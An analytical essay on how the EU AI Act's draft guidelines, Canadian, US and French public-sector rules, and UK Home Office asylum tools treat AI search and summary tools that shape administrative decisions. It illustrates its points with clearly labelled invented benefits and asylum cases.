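Under paragraph 107 of the draft, the decisive factor in such cases should be the part the task plays in reaching the decision, and its "proximity to the final human decision". Paragraph 108 adds that output meant to inform a human's assessment can be preparatory only if it is a general input, such as supplementary information. A specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case does not qualify. In the European Commission's example, a tool refers an official to the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a decision on benefits. The tool is probably exempt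 because it does not analyse the claimant's case.

Proximity to the decision is a reasonable guide to the influence of recommendations, which come just before it and point to a result. Proximity works badly for retrieval, since the search was furthest from the caseworker's signature but limited every step after it.

Proximity to the decision still matters to some extent, because an early output usually passes through several more people, each of whom can correct it or give it little weight. But this protection depends on those people having other sources. If the recommendation, the draft letter and the caseworker's own view all rest on the same eight pages, the extra steps do not correct anything.

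Paragraph 107 also mentions the task's role, which leaves room for a better reading. A search tool that staff use alongside the file has a smaller role than one that replaces the file. In its chapter on asylum, the European Commission writes that assistance with a decision includes earlier stages of the examination, such as analysing interviews and documents. An early step can therefore be high-risk. The draft doesn't provide a way to tell when an early step has settled the case without analysing anything.

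### Profiling and systems with several parts

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, so whether a tool is exempt can depend on that definition. A program that scores people's creditworthiness evaluates their economic situation, which counts as profiling, so its provider cannot claim the exemption for preparatory tasks.

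Summaries are harder to classify. According to the European Commission, profiling requires an evaluation of the person, which always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. A provider could argue that a summary saying "able to walk 50 metres" only repeats the doctor's judgement. If the model read three letters and wrote "mobility moderately limited", the model would be adding a judgement. Language models often paraphrase, so a single tool might write the first kind of summary about one claimant and the second kind about another.

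The draft is stricter about systems with several parts. Under paragraph 75, if the joint output of several AI systems materially influences an individual decision, they count as one system, and exemptions for single parts no longer apply. In the European Commission's border control example, one module calculates how often people on various routes overstay their visas, and a simple rules engine applies the rates to named travellers and flags some for further checks. The module produces only statistics and the rules engine isn't AI, so neither would be high-risk alone, but together they are. This rule handles divided responsibility better than Article 22 did before SCHUFA, when a credit agency and a bank could each say the other was responsible.

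Paragraph 76 lets a preparatory function keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. Mr Hale's search fed the summary and the summary fed the recommendation, so all three would be high-risk, and the rules would apply to the step that failed.

Suppose the agency switches off the recommendation. The search then feeds only a summary, and if that summary counts as neutral, the search and the summary may both be exempt. The caseworker still doesn't see page 112. Article 22 probably wouldn't cover a summary alone either, so an agency could avoid both laws by removing the one output that its staff could check against the summary.

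### Asylum officers and judges

The European Commission discusses summaries most directly in its examples on asylum. Annex III covers systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. A tool is high-risk if it uses the substance of a live case to prioritise issues, highlight inconsistencies, validate or challenge evidence, or recommend next steps. This includes checking whether a document is authentic and guessing an applicant's region of origin from a recording of their speech.

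Among the exempt preparatory tasks are transcribing interviews, translating the transcripts and producing "neutral summaries for the file". The summariser must not suggest outcomes or next steps. It also loses the exemption if it adds anything that the applicant did not say, assesses credibility, or links the applicant's statements to the legal framework. (Britain's Home Office also summarises asylum interviews with AI, but the Act does not apply there.)

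None of the limits on summaries concerns omissions, even though the European Commission worries about omissions elsewhere in the same chapter. A tool that files documents into folders must not leave any out. A tool that extracts travel data from a phone must supply all the location data "without preferring one piece of information over another". A summariser could not meet either requirement, because a summary is useful only if it leaves things out. In another example, the Commission describes an interview summary it considers harmless as "non-prioritised", but choosing ten sentences from a three-hour interview means prioritising some parts over others.

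For courts, Annex III covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Under Recital 61, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". The recital excludes purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments. The European Commission adds that "researching" does not include mere retrieval. Annex III therefore generally does not cover a search engine that finds case law by keyword or area of law, but it does cover a tool that analyses the facts of a case and picks relevant precedents.

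The distinction makes sense because a judge who searches by keyword has to work out what the case is about, while the high-risk tool does that for the judge. But it is becoming hard to apply. The European Commission also exempts a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language. A judge could paste a paragraph of facts into its search box and get the same ten precedents that the high-risk tool would pick.

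The draft is stricter about summaries for judges than about summaries for asylum officers. Transcribing a hearing is not high-risk, but using AI to summarise the transcript or select the key arguments could be. The European Commission would not classify a tool that searches the evidence and reconstructs a timeline from it as high-risk, on the assumption that this involves no analysis. But reconstructing a timeline requires deciding which events to include and which of two conflicting dates to use.

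The rule for courts may also cover AI used by experts the court appoints. In the European Commission's view, these experts may be acting on the court's behalf, so a tool for preparing their reports could be high-risk even if the judge never uses AI. Lawyers and experts who work for one side do not count as acting for the court. A judge can expect them to be partial, and the other side can challenge their work.

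### Three versions of one tool

An invented case shows where the exemption stops applying. Ms Amin applies for asylum in an EU country. In her first interview she says that soldiers arrested her in March, and in her second she says May. A psychologist's letter further back in the file explains that trauma has damaged her memory for dates. The letter does not contain the word "arrest". The officer handling her claim uses one of three versions of a tool.

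| Version | What the officer sees | Probable status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search for "arrest" | The two passages from the interviews | Not high-risk |
| Neutral summary | "She said that soldiers arrested her in March. In her second interview she said May." | Exempt as a preparatory task |
| Summary that flags inconsistencies | The same two sentences, followed by "The dates are inconsistent." | High-risk |

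The keyword search is the easiest to classify. If it only matches letters, it may not be an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system that infers how to produce its output. The officer also chose the word "arrest" herself, and she knows she has seen only search results.

The second and third versions differ by four words. An officer who reads both dates hardly needs to be told that they conflict. The European Commission would even exempt a tool that highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements, provided that it does not judge their significance. Such a tool could therefore highlight "March" and "May", but it would become high-risk if it called them inconsistent.

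Those four words matter. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in every file will find plenty, and officers may get used to reading files as lists of contradictions. "Inconsistent" is also a judgement about the evidence, which an officer might repeat in the refusal. Once the third version is high-risk, the requirements apply to the whole tool, including how it selects material.

However, all three versions omit the psychologist's letter, which is probably what matters most to Ms Amin. The officer can check in a few seconds whether the dates conflict, but nothing in the second version would lead her to look for the letter. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk rules can delete the last sentence without fixing the omission, which is the larger problem.

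The exemption could also discourage a useful feature. If the tool added, "A psychologist's letter may explain the difference," it would help the officer decide fairly. But the tool would then be using one piece of evidence to assess another, which would almost certainly make it high-risk.

### Whether a provider can know that a summary is neutral

The provider must decide whether its own system qualifies before selling it or putting it into service. The provider therefore needs to know that the summaries will be neutral before it has seen the files that the tool will summarise.

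Some kinds of neutrality are easy to design and test. A provider can instruct the model not to recommend anything, search a few thousand summaries for words like "credible", and check that every sentence has a source in the file. But the provider can't tell from these checks whether a summary leaves out something important, because importance depends on the case and the law. In Mr Hale's case, a note about a second walk is worth including because the rules for his benefit use the word "repeatedly".

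If the model has no information about the legal test, it may leave out the note as a minor detail. If the provider instructs it to look for evidence on each part of the test, the summary will be better but may link the claimant's statements to the legal framework, and an asylum summariser that does this loses its exemption. A provider might avoid this problem by listing neutral topics, such as "distance", "pain" and "recovery time", without mentioning the law. This is sensible, although whoever writes the list has already done some of the legal analysis.

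The European Commission has serious reasons to keep the test simple. A provider has to classify its product before people use it, when there is no evidence yet of its actual influence. Errors in transcription and translation can also ruin a claim, and the Commission acknowledges that errors in court transcripts may affect fundamental rights. If every tool with a potentially harmful error were high-risk, the exemption would cover almost nothing, and small software firms would face the same paperwork for a transcription tool as for a system that scores applicants. Instead, the draft exempts only a few kinds of task, interpreted narrowly. Exempt tools must still comply with the GDPR, including its duty of accuracy.

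All this justifies a test that providers can apply before they sell a product, but not one that ignores omissions, which they can also measure in advance. Suppose a tool leaves out a decisive fact in 6 per cent of files, as in the invented benefits office. If people who know the law compare 50 randomly chosen summaries with the full files, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one omission. The provider would need realistic files and a few weeks of skilled work, which is not much for a product that may prepare thousands of decisions.

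In the draft, the European Commission asks the provider to use the self-assessment to describe the system's purpose, explain why it falls under Annex III, name the condition that exempts it and say why it does no profiling. An honest provider could complete all four parts without comparing any summaries with their sources.

Outsiders will see even less. The provider must register an exempt system in an EU database, but the entry now gives only basic details, the system's purpose and the exemption condition the provider relies on (European Commission, *Annex VIII*). Until July 2026, the entry also had to include "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption (earlier wording in Statewatch, *Annex II*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed this requirement to reduce costs, while describing registration as crucial for public accountability. A journalist may therefore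 find an entry that lists "preparatory task" and have no way of learning why the provider thought the
 system qualified.

Market surveillance authorities can demand the full assessment and order a provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also penalize a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. These powers could make providers careful, but an authority needs some reason to investigate. Complaints are unlikely to provide one, because people seldom know what a summary left out.

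### Oversight and explanation for high-risk systems

High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias.

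Awareness of automation bias would not have helped Mr Hale's caseworker much, since nothing on her screen looked suspicious. Information about the system's limitations might have helped her more. If the provider had told her that the search often misses handwritten notes, she would have had a reason to look for one. Article 14 is useful against omissions to the extent that providers measure them and tell users the results.

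*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unequally between providers and deployers. The division matters because a provider can write a clear warning, but the agency using the system decides how many cases each person handles in a day. A caseworker with ten minutes for a 140-page file may have to rely on the AI's summary even if they are fully aware of automation bias.

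According to the European Commission's text of Annex VIII, public bodies that deploy high-risk systems must also register a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. If the GDPR required a data protection impact assessment, they must register a summary of that too, which the GDPR alone does not require them to publish.

Article 86 is the most useful provision for the person affected. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the deployer must have based a decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than a system for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

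This right is based on AI's influence on a decision, and its wording does not include "solely". It fits Mr Hale's situation far better than the GDPR's right to an explanation. If the recommendation were switched on, the agency would have to tell him that AI searched his file, summarised the results and recommended refusal.

How much this helps depends on the level of detail. Mr Hale could do nothing with an explanation that described the AI's role only as "We used AI to assist our staff". The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and react to it. BEUC wants deployers to disclose the specific data that the system used. For Mr Hale, that could mean a list of the pages used for the summary. He would see that the list included page 12 but not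 his physiotherapist's note, and he would know what to write in his appeal.

But the right under Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. If the agency uses a neutral AI summary with no recommendation, Mr Hale doesn't have this right, because the AI is assumed to have had no material influence on his case. He therefore can't use Article 86 to find out whether that assumption is true.

### The delay to December 2027

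These rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that also trimmed the database entries.

The rules apply to a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that installs a high-risk tool in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three years before the requirements apply. It is unclear which changes would count as significant for a tool built on a language model. Replacing the model looks like a significant change of design, but adding a line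 to the prompt might not count, even if it alters every summary.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. However, the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is among the postponed provisions. Until December 2027, a deployer can argue that no such system is legally high-risk yet and that Article 86 therefore does not yet require an explanation.

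The draft guidelines may still change. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December, so the examples of neutral summaries and search tools are still those in the May draft. A requirement to test summaries for omissions would fit easily into the final text.

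The European Commission can also change the exemption itself. Under Article 6(7), it must delete any of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows this is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection. It may also modify the conditions, but only on evidence that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk, and without lowering the overall level of protection. Deleting the condition on preparatory tasks would be a drastic remedy for bad summaries, because many harmless indexes would also lose the exemption.

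## Public-sector rules in Canada, France and the United States

Canada's federal rules on automated decision-making apply even to a tool that gives staff a neutral summary with no recommendation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists "a summary of relevant client information for officers to determine eligibility" among the tools covered. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agency might avoid the high-risk rules by giving its staff only a neutral summary.

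Canada, the United States and France all have rules for their own public bodies that can apply even when a human makes the final decision, but the rules differ in how much influence a system must have. In Canada, the system only has to assist an official's judgment. In the United States, its output has to be a "principal basis" for the decision. The French rule applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" algorithmic processing, and the agency must then explain how much the algorithm contributed.

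The French rule is a statute that courts apply, while the Canadian and American rules are instructions from the centre of government to its agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, describes the American instructions as "intermediate instruments" that turn general principles into structures and procedures.

### Canada: assisting judgment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive applies when a federal department uses such a system for an administrative decision, such as refusing a disability benefit. Administrative decisions are roughly those that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.

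The scope guide makes it hard to argue that a system falls outside the rules because it is far from the final decision. A system partly automates a decision if it "provides information to an officer", and it can do so "at any point in the decision-making process". The guide also lists presenting an officer with information from several sources as a covered activity, which probably includes the search that missed page 112 of Mr Hale's file.

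The word "judgment" limits the scope of the rules. They cover a program that triages applications by complexity using criteria it generated itself, but not one that checks whether an applicant has filled in every field, applies an age limit set by regulation, or forwards emails according to defined keywords. This distinction works well for most office software, but a keyword rule could misdirect Mr Hale's change-of-address letter just as easily as a language model could.

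Before using a covered system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that gives the system an impact level from I to IV. In the directive's 2023 text, every department must test for bias and for "other factors that may unfairly impact the outcomes". A search that tends to miss handwritten notes would fit that description. Departments must also monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision. Further duties at higher levels include telling people that the department uses automation, getting outside review, training staff and giving an explanation to people refused a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring.

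Departments score their own systems using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it. A benefits summariser with 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, would fall in Level III, "high impact". If the department earned at least 80 per cent of the available marks for its precautions, it would deduct 15 per cent from the risk score, lowering it to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and moving the summariser to Level II. Under the 2023 text, a Level III system needed approval from the department's most senior official, but a Level II system did not.

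A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about precautions, this means it gets no credit. But a lower score is better on questions about risk, so a department that has never looked into a problem can get a better score than one that looked and found it.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It excludes the Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems, though the government encourages departments to follow as much of it as they can for those systems. The directive covers pilots that affect real people but not research on sample data. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Departments can also apply to a central review board for an exception.

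The rules are harder to apply when a caseworker pastes Mr Hale's file into a general chatbot for a summary on her own initiative. The summary would still assist her judgment, but there is no project for anyone to assess. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa distinguishes occasional summarising, which may not need disclosure, from systematic use in administrative processes, which should be disclosed and might need an impact assessment.

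The secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance. The Treasury Board may respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, which is a wide formal power. How often departments comply is much less clear. Scassa writes that departments' impact assessments are meant to be available on the government's open data portal "and some are".

The Canadian government launched its federal AI Register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. They came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations, and 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. About a quarter of the entries did not specify the data involved. These figures do not measure compliance with the directive, because the register mixes systems that the directive covers with many that it does not. Officials also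 assembled this early version from existing documents, so an organisation may be missing only because those documents did not include it.

Das and colleagues are more useful on what the tools do. One system at the employment department highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Das and colleagues argue that systems which retrieve and summarise move an officer's discretion "from interpretation to verification". This is a hypothesis about influence, because they studied the wording of the register and not officers' work, but it describes Mr Hale's caseworker quite well. The second version of the register is due by the end of 2026, and the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* recorded "substantial progress" in June.

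### The United States: a principal basis

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. Its current memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), applies the strictest duties to *high-impact AI*. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's rights or access to government services. The definition can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision.

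The memo does not explain how much weight makes an output a principal basis. The word "a" helps Mr Hale because it allows for a decision to have more than one principal basis. His refusal rested on the line "able to walk 50 metres", which the caseworker read only in an AI summary. But the agency could reply that the basis was the doctor's note on page 12 and that the summary was only a way of reading it. A footnote gives the agency some support, since it says that AI may form part of a decision process in a high-impact area without its output being a principal basis for the result.

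Section 6 lists purposes for which AI is "presumed to be high-impact", including the adjudication of requests for benefits. But the list begins by referring to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision". Read literally, this means an agency has to find that the summary is a principal basis before the presumption applies, which would make the presumption redundant. Section 4 suggests a better reading. An official who decides that a tool in a listed category isn't high-impact has to notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. That duty only makes sense if a tool can be on the list before anyone has decided whether it is high-impact.

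The memo that M-25-21 replaced was broader on this point. Its presumptions, which agencies could rebut, covered AI used to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed decision. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much the two memos share and notes that the new one merges separate categories for rights and safety. For a summariser, the change of wording matters more than the merger, because it is easier to show that a summary influenced a decision than that it was a principal basis for it.

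The Office of Management and Budget recognised upstream influence elsewhere in the same document. Section 7 includes cases where AI "merely informs" a decision and cases where the people involved do not know how far it influenced them. But Section 7 only describes risks, and the duties still depend on the definition of high-impact AI.

An agency must test a high-impact tool before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool, monitor the tool, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by an "AI-enabled" decision should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies have no separate duty to tell them that AI played a part, so Mr Hale might not know to ask about a summary.

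The memo does not cover national security systems, and its duties for high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt. A Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report waivers to OMB. As far as the law allows, it must also publish summaries of its waivers and of its decisions that listed tools are not high-impact. These summaries give outsiders more information than the EU's slimmed-down database, since a journalist could read the agency's reason.

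Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices or stop using the affected AI functions. The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among those that had met the requirements. Others still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some had reclassified their tools. Reclassifying a tool may correct an overcautious label, but it also exempts the tool from the minimum practices without changing what it does, so a count of compliant agencies is of little use unless somebody checks the labels.

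In hiring, the rules that apply to an AI tool depend heavily on how its use is classified. The list in Section 6 includes pre-employment screening and hiring. Yet according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel agency advised in August that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. That could be right for a tool that corrects the layout of a CV, but it is harder to accept for one that summarises 400 applications for a manager who will read only the summaries.

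Outside audits have so far examined the rules more than agencies' labels. In January 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

### France: how much the algorithm contributed

France took a different route in its Law for a Digital Republic of 2016. The rule is now Article L. 311-3-1 of the code that governs relations between the public and the administration. It applies to an individual decision taken "on the basis of algorithmic processing" (*sur le fondement d'un traitement algorithmique*), and the decision must carry an explicit notice of this. If the person asks, the agency must explain in an intelligible form:

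- the "degree and manner" in which the algorithmic processing contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters it applied to the person's situation and, where relevant, their weights
- the operations it carried out.

The first item, the degree of contribution, is the closest any of the three countries comes to a duty to report influence. It would be nearly pointless if the rule covered only fully automated decisions, because the algorithm's contribution would always be total. Public bodies with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules behind the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions.

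Exceptions cover protected secrets such as national defence, public security and the detection of offences, so some fraud-detection tools could remain undisclosed. Someone whose request fails can go to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs (CADA), an independent body that gives advisory opinions on access to official documents, and then to an administrative court.

The strongest penalty again depends on who decided. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it lacks the required notice, but the statute does not automatically void a decision that a human took with an algorithm's help. An agency that leaves the notice off Mr Hale's refusal therefore breaks the rule, but the refusal is not void for that reason alone.

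There is no official figure for how often French agencies include the notice. The Observatoire des algorithmes publics, which Scassa mentions, keeps an inventory of known public-sector algorithms, but it can't be used to count the letters that omitted a required notice.

### Parcoursup

French students apply to most higher education courses through Parcoursup, an online platform launched in 2018. A national algorithm takes each course's ranking of applicants, applies quotas (for example, for students with grants) and sends out offers. The government published the algorithm's source code in 2018. Most of the debate has been about the earlier step, in which each course ranks its applicants.

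A committee of teachers is responsible for that ranking. A popular course may receive thousands of applications, so many committees first use a spreadsheet or a tool from the ministry to calculate a score from grades and other information, and then deliberate. The weights used in the score can determine much of the ranking before any discussion. Suppose one applicant has 16 out of 20 in mathematics and 10 in French, and another has 12 and 15. The first leads by 14.2 to 12.9 if mathematics counts for 70 per cent, but the second leads by 13.8 to 12.4 if it counts for 40 per cent.

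The teachers exercise a kind of human judgment once, when they choose the formula's weights, but they may never apply it to the person in 2,400th place. A committee with a few days is likely to reread the files near the expected cut-off and leave the rest roughly where the spreadsheet put them. Someone whose grades fell during a long illness would depend on the committee noticing a file that the formula had ranked far below the cut-off.

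The 2018 law that set up the admissions procedure included a special rule for these local algorithms to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. A university could satisfy the general disclosure rules by telling applicants that they could ask for the criteria, how it examined their application and the educational reasons for the decision. Outsiders had no equivalent right.

In February 2019 the administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the University of the Antilles to give the students' union UNEF the procedures and source code for its algorithms. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned that decision in June, holding that only applicants could obtain such information, and only about their own cases. UNEF then challenged this restriction as unconstitutional in another case, and the Conseil d'État referred the question to the Constitutional Council.

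In its ruling of 3 April 2020, the Council upheld the law on the condition that, after each admissions round, every institution publish the criteria it used and state, where relevant, "to what extent" it used algorithmic processing to examine the applications. The Council accepted that secrecy could protect a committee's deliberations, partly because the law did not allow a decision based exclusively on an algorithm. But it found that once the round was over, withholding the criteria from everyone except the applicants would disproportionately restrict the constitutional right of access to administrative documents.

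Universities and other institutions have since published reports for their courses on Parcoursup. The reports follow a common template, with a table that labels the importance of each criterion, such as "essential" or "complementary". Many state in almost the same words that algorithmic processing carried out part of the analysis to help the committee and did not replace it. Some add that the processing calculated an average from grades and teachers' assessments. Since 2023 the platform has also shown applicants percentage weights for the broad groups of criteria before they apply.

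This helps a student who wants to know whether mathematics matters more than French, but it reveals little about how much the committee relied on the algorithm. The phrase "to help the committee" would be true whether the committee reordered half the list or approved the spreadsheet in ten minutes. A committee that calculates a ranking before it deliberates could publish how many applicants changed places afterwards and how far they moved. If 40 out of 3,000 changed places, readers would have a much better idea of what the deliberation added. A small number wouldn't prove that the teachers were careless, since they might have designed a formula they agreed with. The Council required institutions to state the extent of the algorithm's use but did not say how to measure it, and institutions have used the standard sentence instead.

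### One summariser under three rules

Suppose Mr Hale's agency uses AI to search and summarise benefits files, the AI makes no recommendations, and each country's rule applies to the agency.

| Rule | Does the tool fall under it? | What Mr Hale could get | Where the agency's own view matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | Yes | Notice and an explanation, with details that depend on the impact level | The answers that set the impact level |
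| US memo M-25-21 | Probably, if staff rely on the summary instead of the file | Human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Whether the summary is a "principal basis" |
| French disclosure rule | Probably, if the refusal rests on the summary | A notice and, on request, an account of the algorithm's contribution | Whether the decision rests on the summary, and how to describe its contribution |

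The Canadian answer is the clearest because the scope guide gives almost exactly this tool as an example, so a department would find it hard to argue that its summariser does not assist judgment. The department's discretion comes later, in the scoring. If the tool reaches one of the higher levels, the explanation has to cover the system's role and its output, so Mr Hale should learn that a summary existed and what it contained about his walking.

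To apply the American rule, the agency should look at what its caseworkers do. In the invented office, staff opened the file in only a quarter of 1,000 cases. In the other 750 they read only the summary, and it is hard to see what else could have been the principal basis for those decisions. The agency might point to a policy that tells staff to consult the whole file, which on paper would make the summary only an aid. Whether the memo's main duties apply would then depend on whether the Chief AI Officer looked at the policy or at how often staff opened the files.

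The French rule would let Mr Hale ask the most useful questions, though perhaps without getting the most useful answers. The agency could describe the tool's contribution as "summarising the file to assist the caseworker", much as universities do. If he asked which data the system processed, the agency could truthfully say all 140 pages, since the search went through every one. Only a proper account of the operations would reveal that the language model received just eight of them. Mr Hale could take a vague reply to CADA and then to court, whereas the Canadian and US rules leave it mainly to other officials to correct an agency's view of its own tool.

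Anyone who wants to test that view later will need the summaries. The US National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that the archives see no "one size fits all" approach to preservation. One factor is whether the agency relies on the material in making decisions, so an agency that plays down a summary's role when it classifies the tool also has a reason not to keep the summary. Even a summary that is a record may count as "intermediary", which lets the agency destroy it after creating the next record. If that next record is the refusal letter, the summary may be gone before Mr Hale's appeal begins.

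## AI summaries and country information in UK asylum decisions

Britain's Home Office gives the caseworkers who decide asylum claims two AI tools. A caseworker must decide whether the applicant genuinely fears persecution for a reason such as her religion or political opinion, and whether persecution is reasonably likely if she goes back. Evidence on the first question comes mostly from her interview, and the Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript. Evidence on the second comes mostly from information about her country, and the Asylum Policy Search tool answers questions about the country.

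All asylum caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that investigated the tools for six months, says both run on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Most public information about the tools comes from that investigation and one official evaluation.

### What the caseworker and the applicant see

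An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The summary tool turns it into a short document that reminds the caseworker what the claim is about. The pilot version did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Mr Hale's summary had a link to page 12, but an asylum caseworker in the pilot who doubted a line would have had to search the transcript for its source.

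The search tool works like a chatbot. A caseworker types a question, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant parts of the Home Office's country notes. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers still need to open the full note. The notes already condense many reports, so the tool's answer is a summary of a summary, although a caseworker who opens the note can check the tool's summary against it.

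The applicant can get the recording and transcript of her interview and can correct the transcript, but she does not get the AI summary. As Illingworth reports, the minister Anna Turley confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office does not specifically tell applicants when it has used AI on their claims.

An omission by the summary tool can also affect what the caseworker asks the search tool. Suppose Ms Amin, the invented asylum seeker who gave two dates for her arrest, had applied in Britain. She spends most of her interview on her arrest at a demonstration, and on page 31 of the transcript she mentions that she taught at an unlicensed school for girls. The summary covers the demonstration but leaves out the school. The caseworker asks the search tool how the authorities treat demonstrators, learns that demonstrators are usually released within days, and refuses the claim. The country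 notes include a long passage on the persecution of teachers, but the caseworker had no reason to ask about teachers. A reviewer who compared the search tool's answer with the notes would find no error.

Ms Amin's caseworker may have one advantage over Mr Hale's because she may have conducted the interview herself. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, includes a July 2025 survey in which 184 of 252 caseworkers said they always or often used an "interview-decide" model. A caseworker who heard about the school in the interview can notice that the summary doesn't mention it. But a different caseworker may make the decision. Even the interviewer may not remember page 31 a month later if she interviews people every week, and a caseworker who needs a summary to get back into a case has presumably forgotten some of it.

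### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried out both tools in 2024 by comparing caseworkers who had them with caseworkers who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Country search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
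| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 per cent of the review time, so caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary and about 49 minutes with one. Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth objects that caseworkers save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. He is probably right about much of the saving, but someone who already knows the outline of a story can also read faster without skipping anything. The times come from the caseworkers' own logs, which aren't enough to tell how much of the saving comes from skipped reading.

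In the Home Office pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and withdrew the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or had missing information. The pilot therefore tested a language model combined with human checking. It found that decisions were of similar quality with and without the tool, but this is weak evidence about the quality of decisions when caseworkers also receive the faulty summaries.

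Even after this screening, 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That seems to be six people, since the Home Office analysed only 26 replies. It left out a second survey because only six people answered. About 11 of the 26 thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. The search tool did better, with 79 per cent of survey respondents confident that it represented the country notes accurately.

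Reviewers scored a sample of decisions in Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system, and a similar proportion passed in both groups. This is limited reassurance, because Tuckett's figures show that only 51 per cent of the decisions sampled between April 2024 and March 2025 were satisfactory. The scores are also in doubt. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors put the figure at 54 per cent and the Home Office at 62 per cent, and the two could not be reconciled.

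The Home Office compared the outcomes of claims, but only roughly. It found no significant difference for the most common nationality and acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test properly for other characteristics. If the summary tool had lowered the share of successful claims from 50 to 45 per cent, a standard statistical test on groups of 334 and 95 cases would have detected the difference only about one time in seven. The totals would also have stayed the same if the tool had turned ten grants into refusals and ten refusals into grants.

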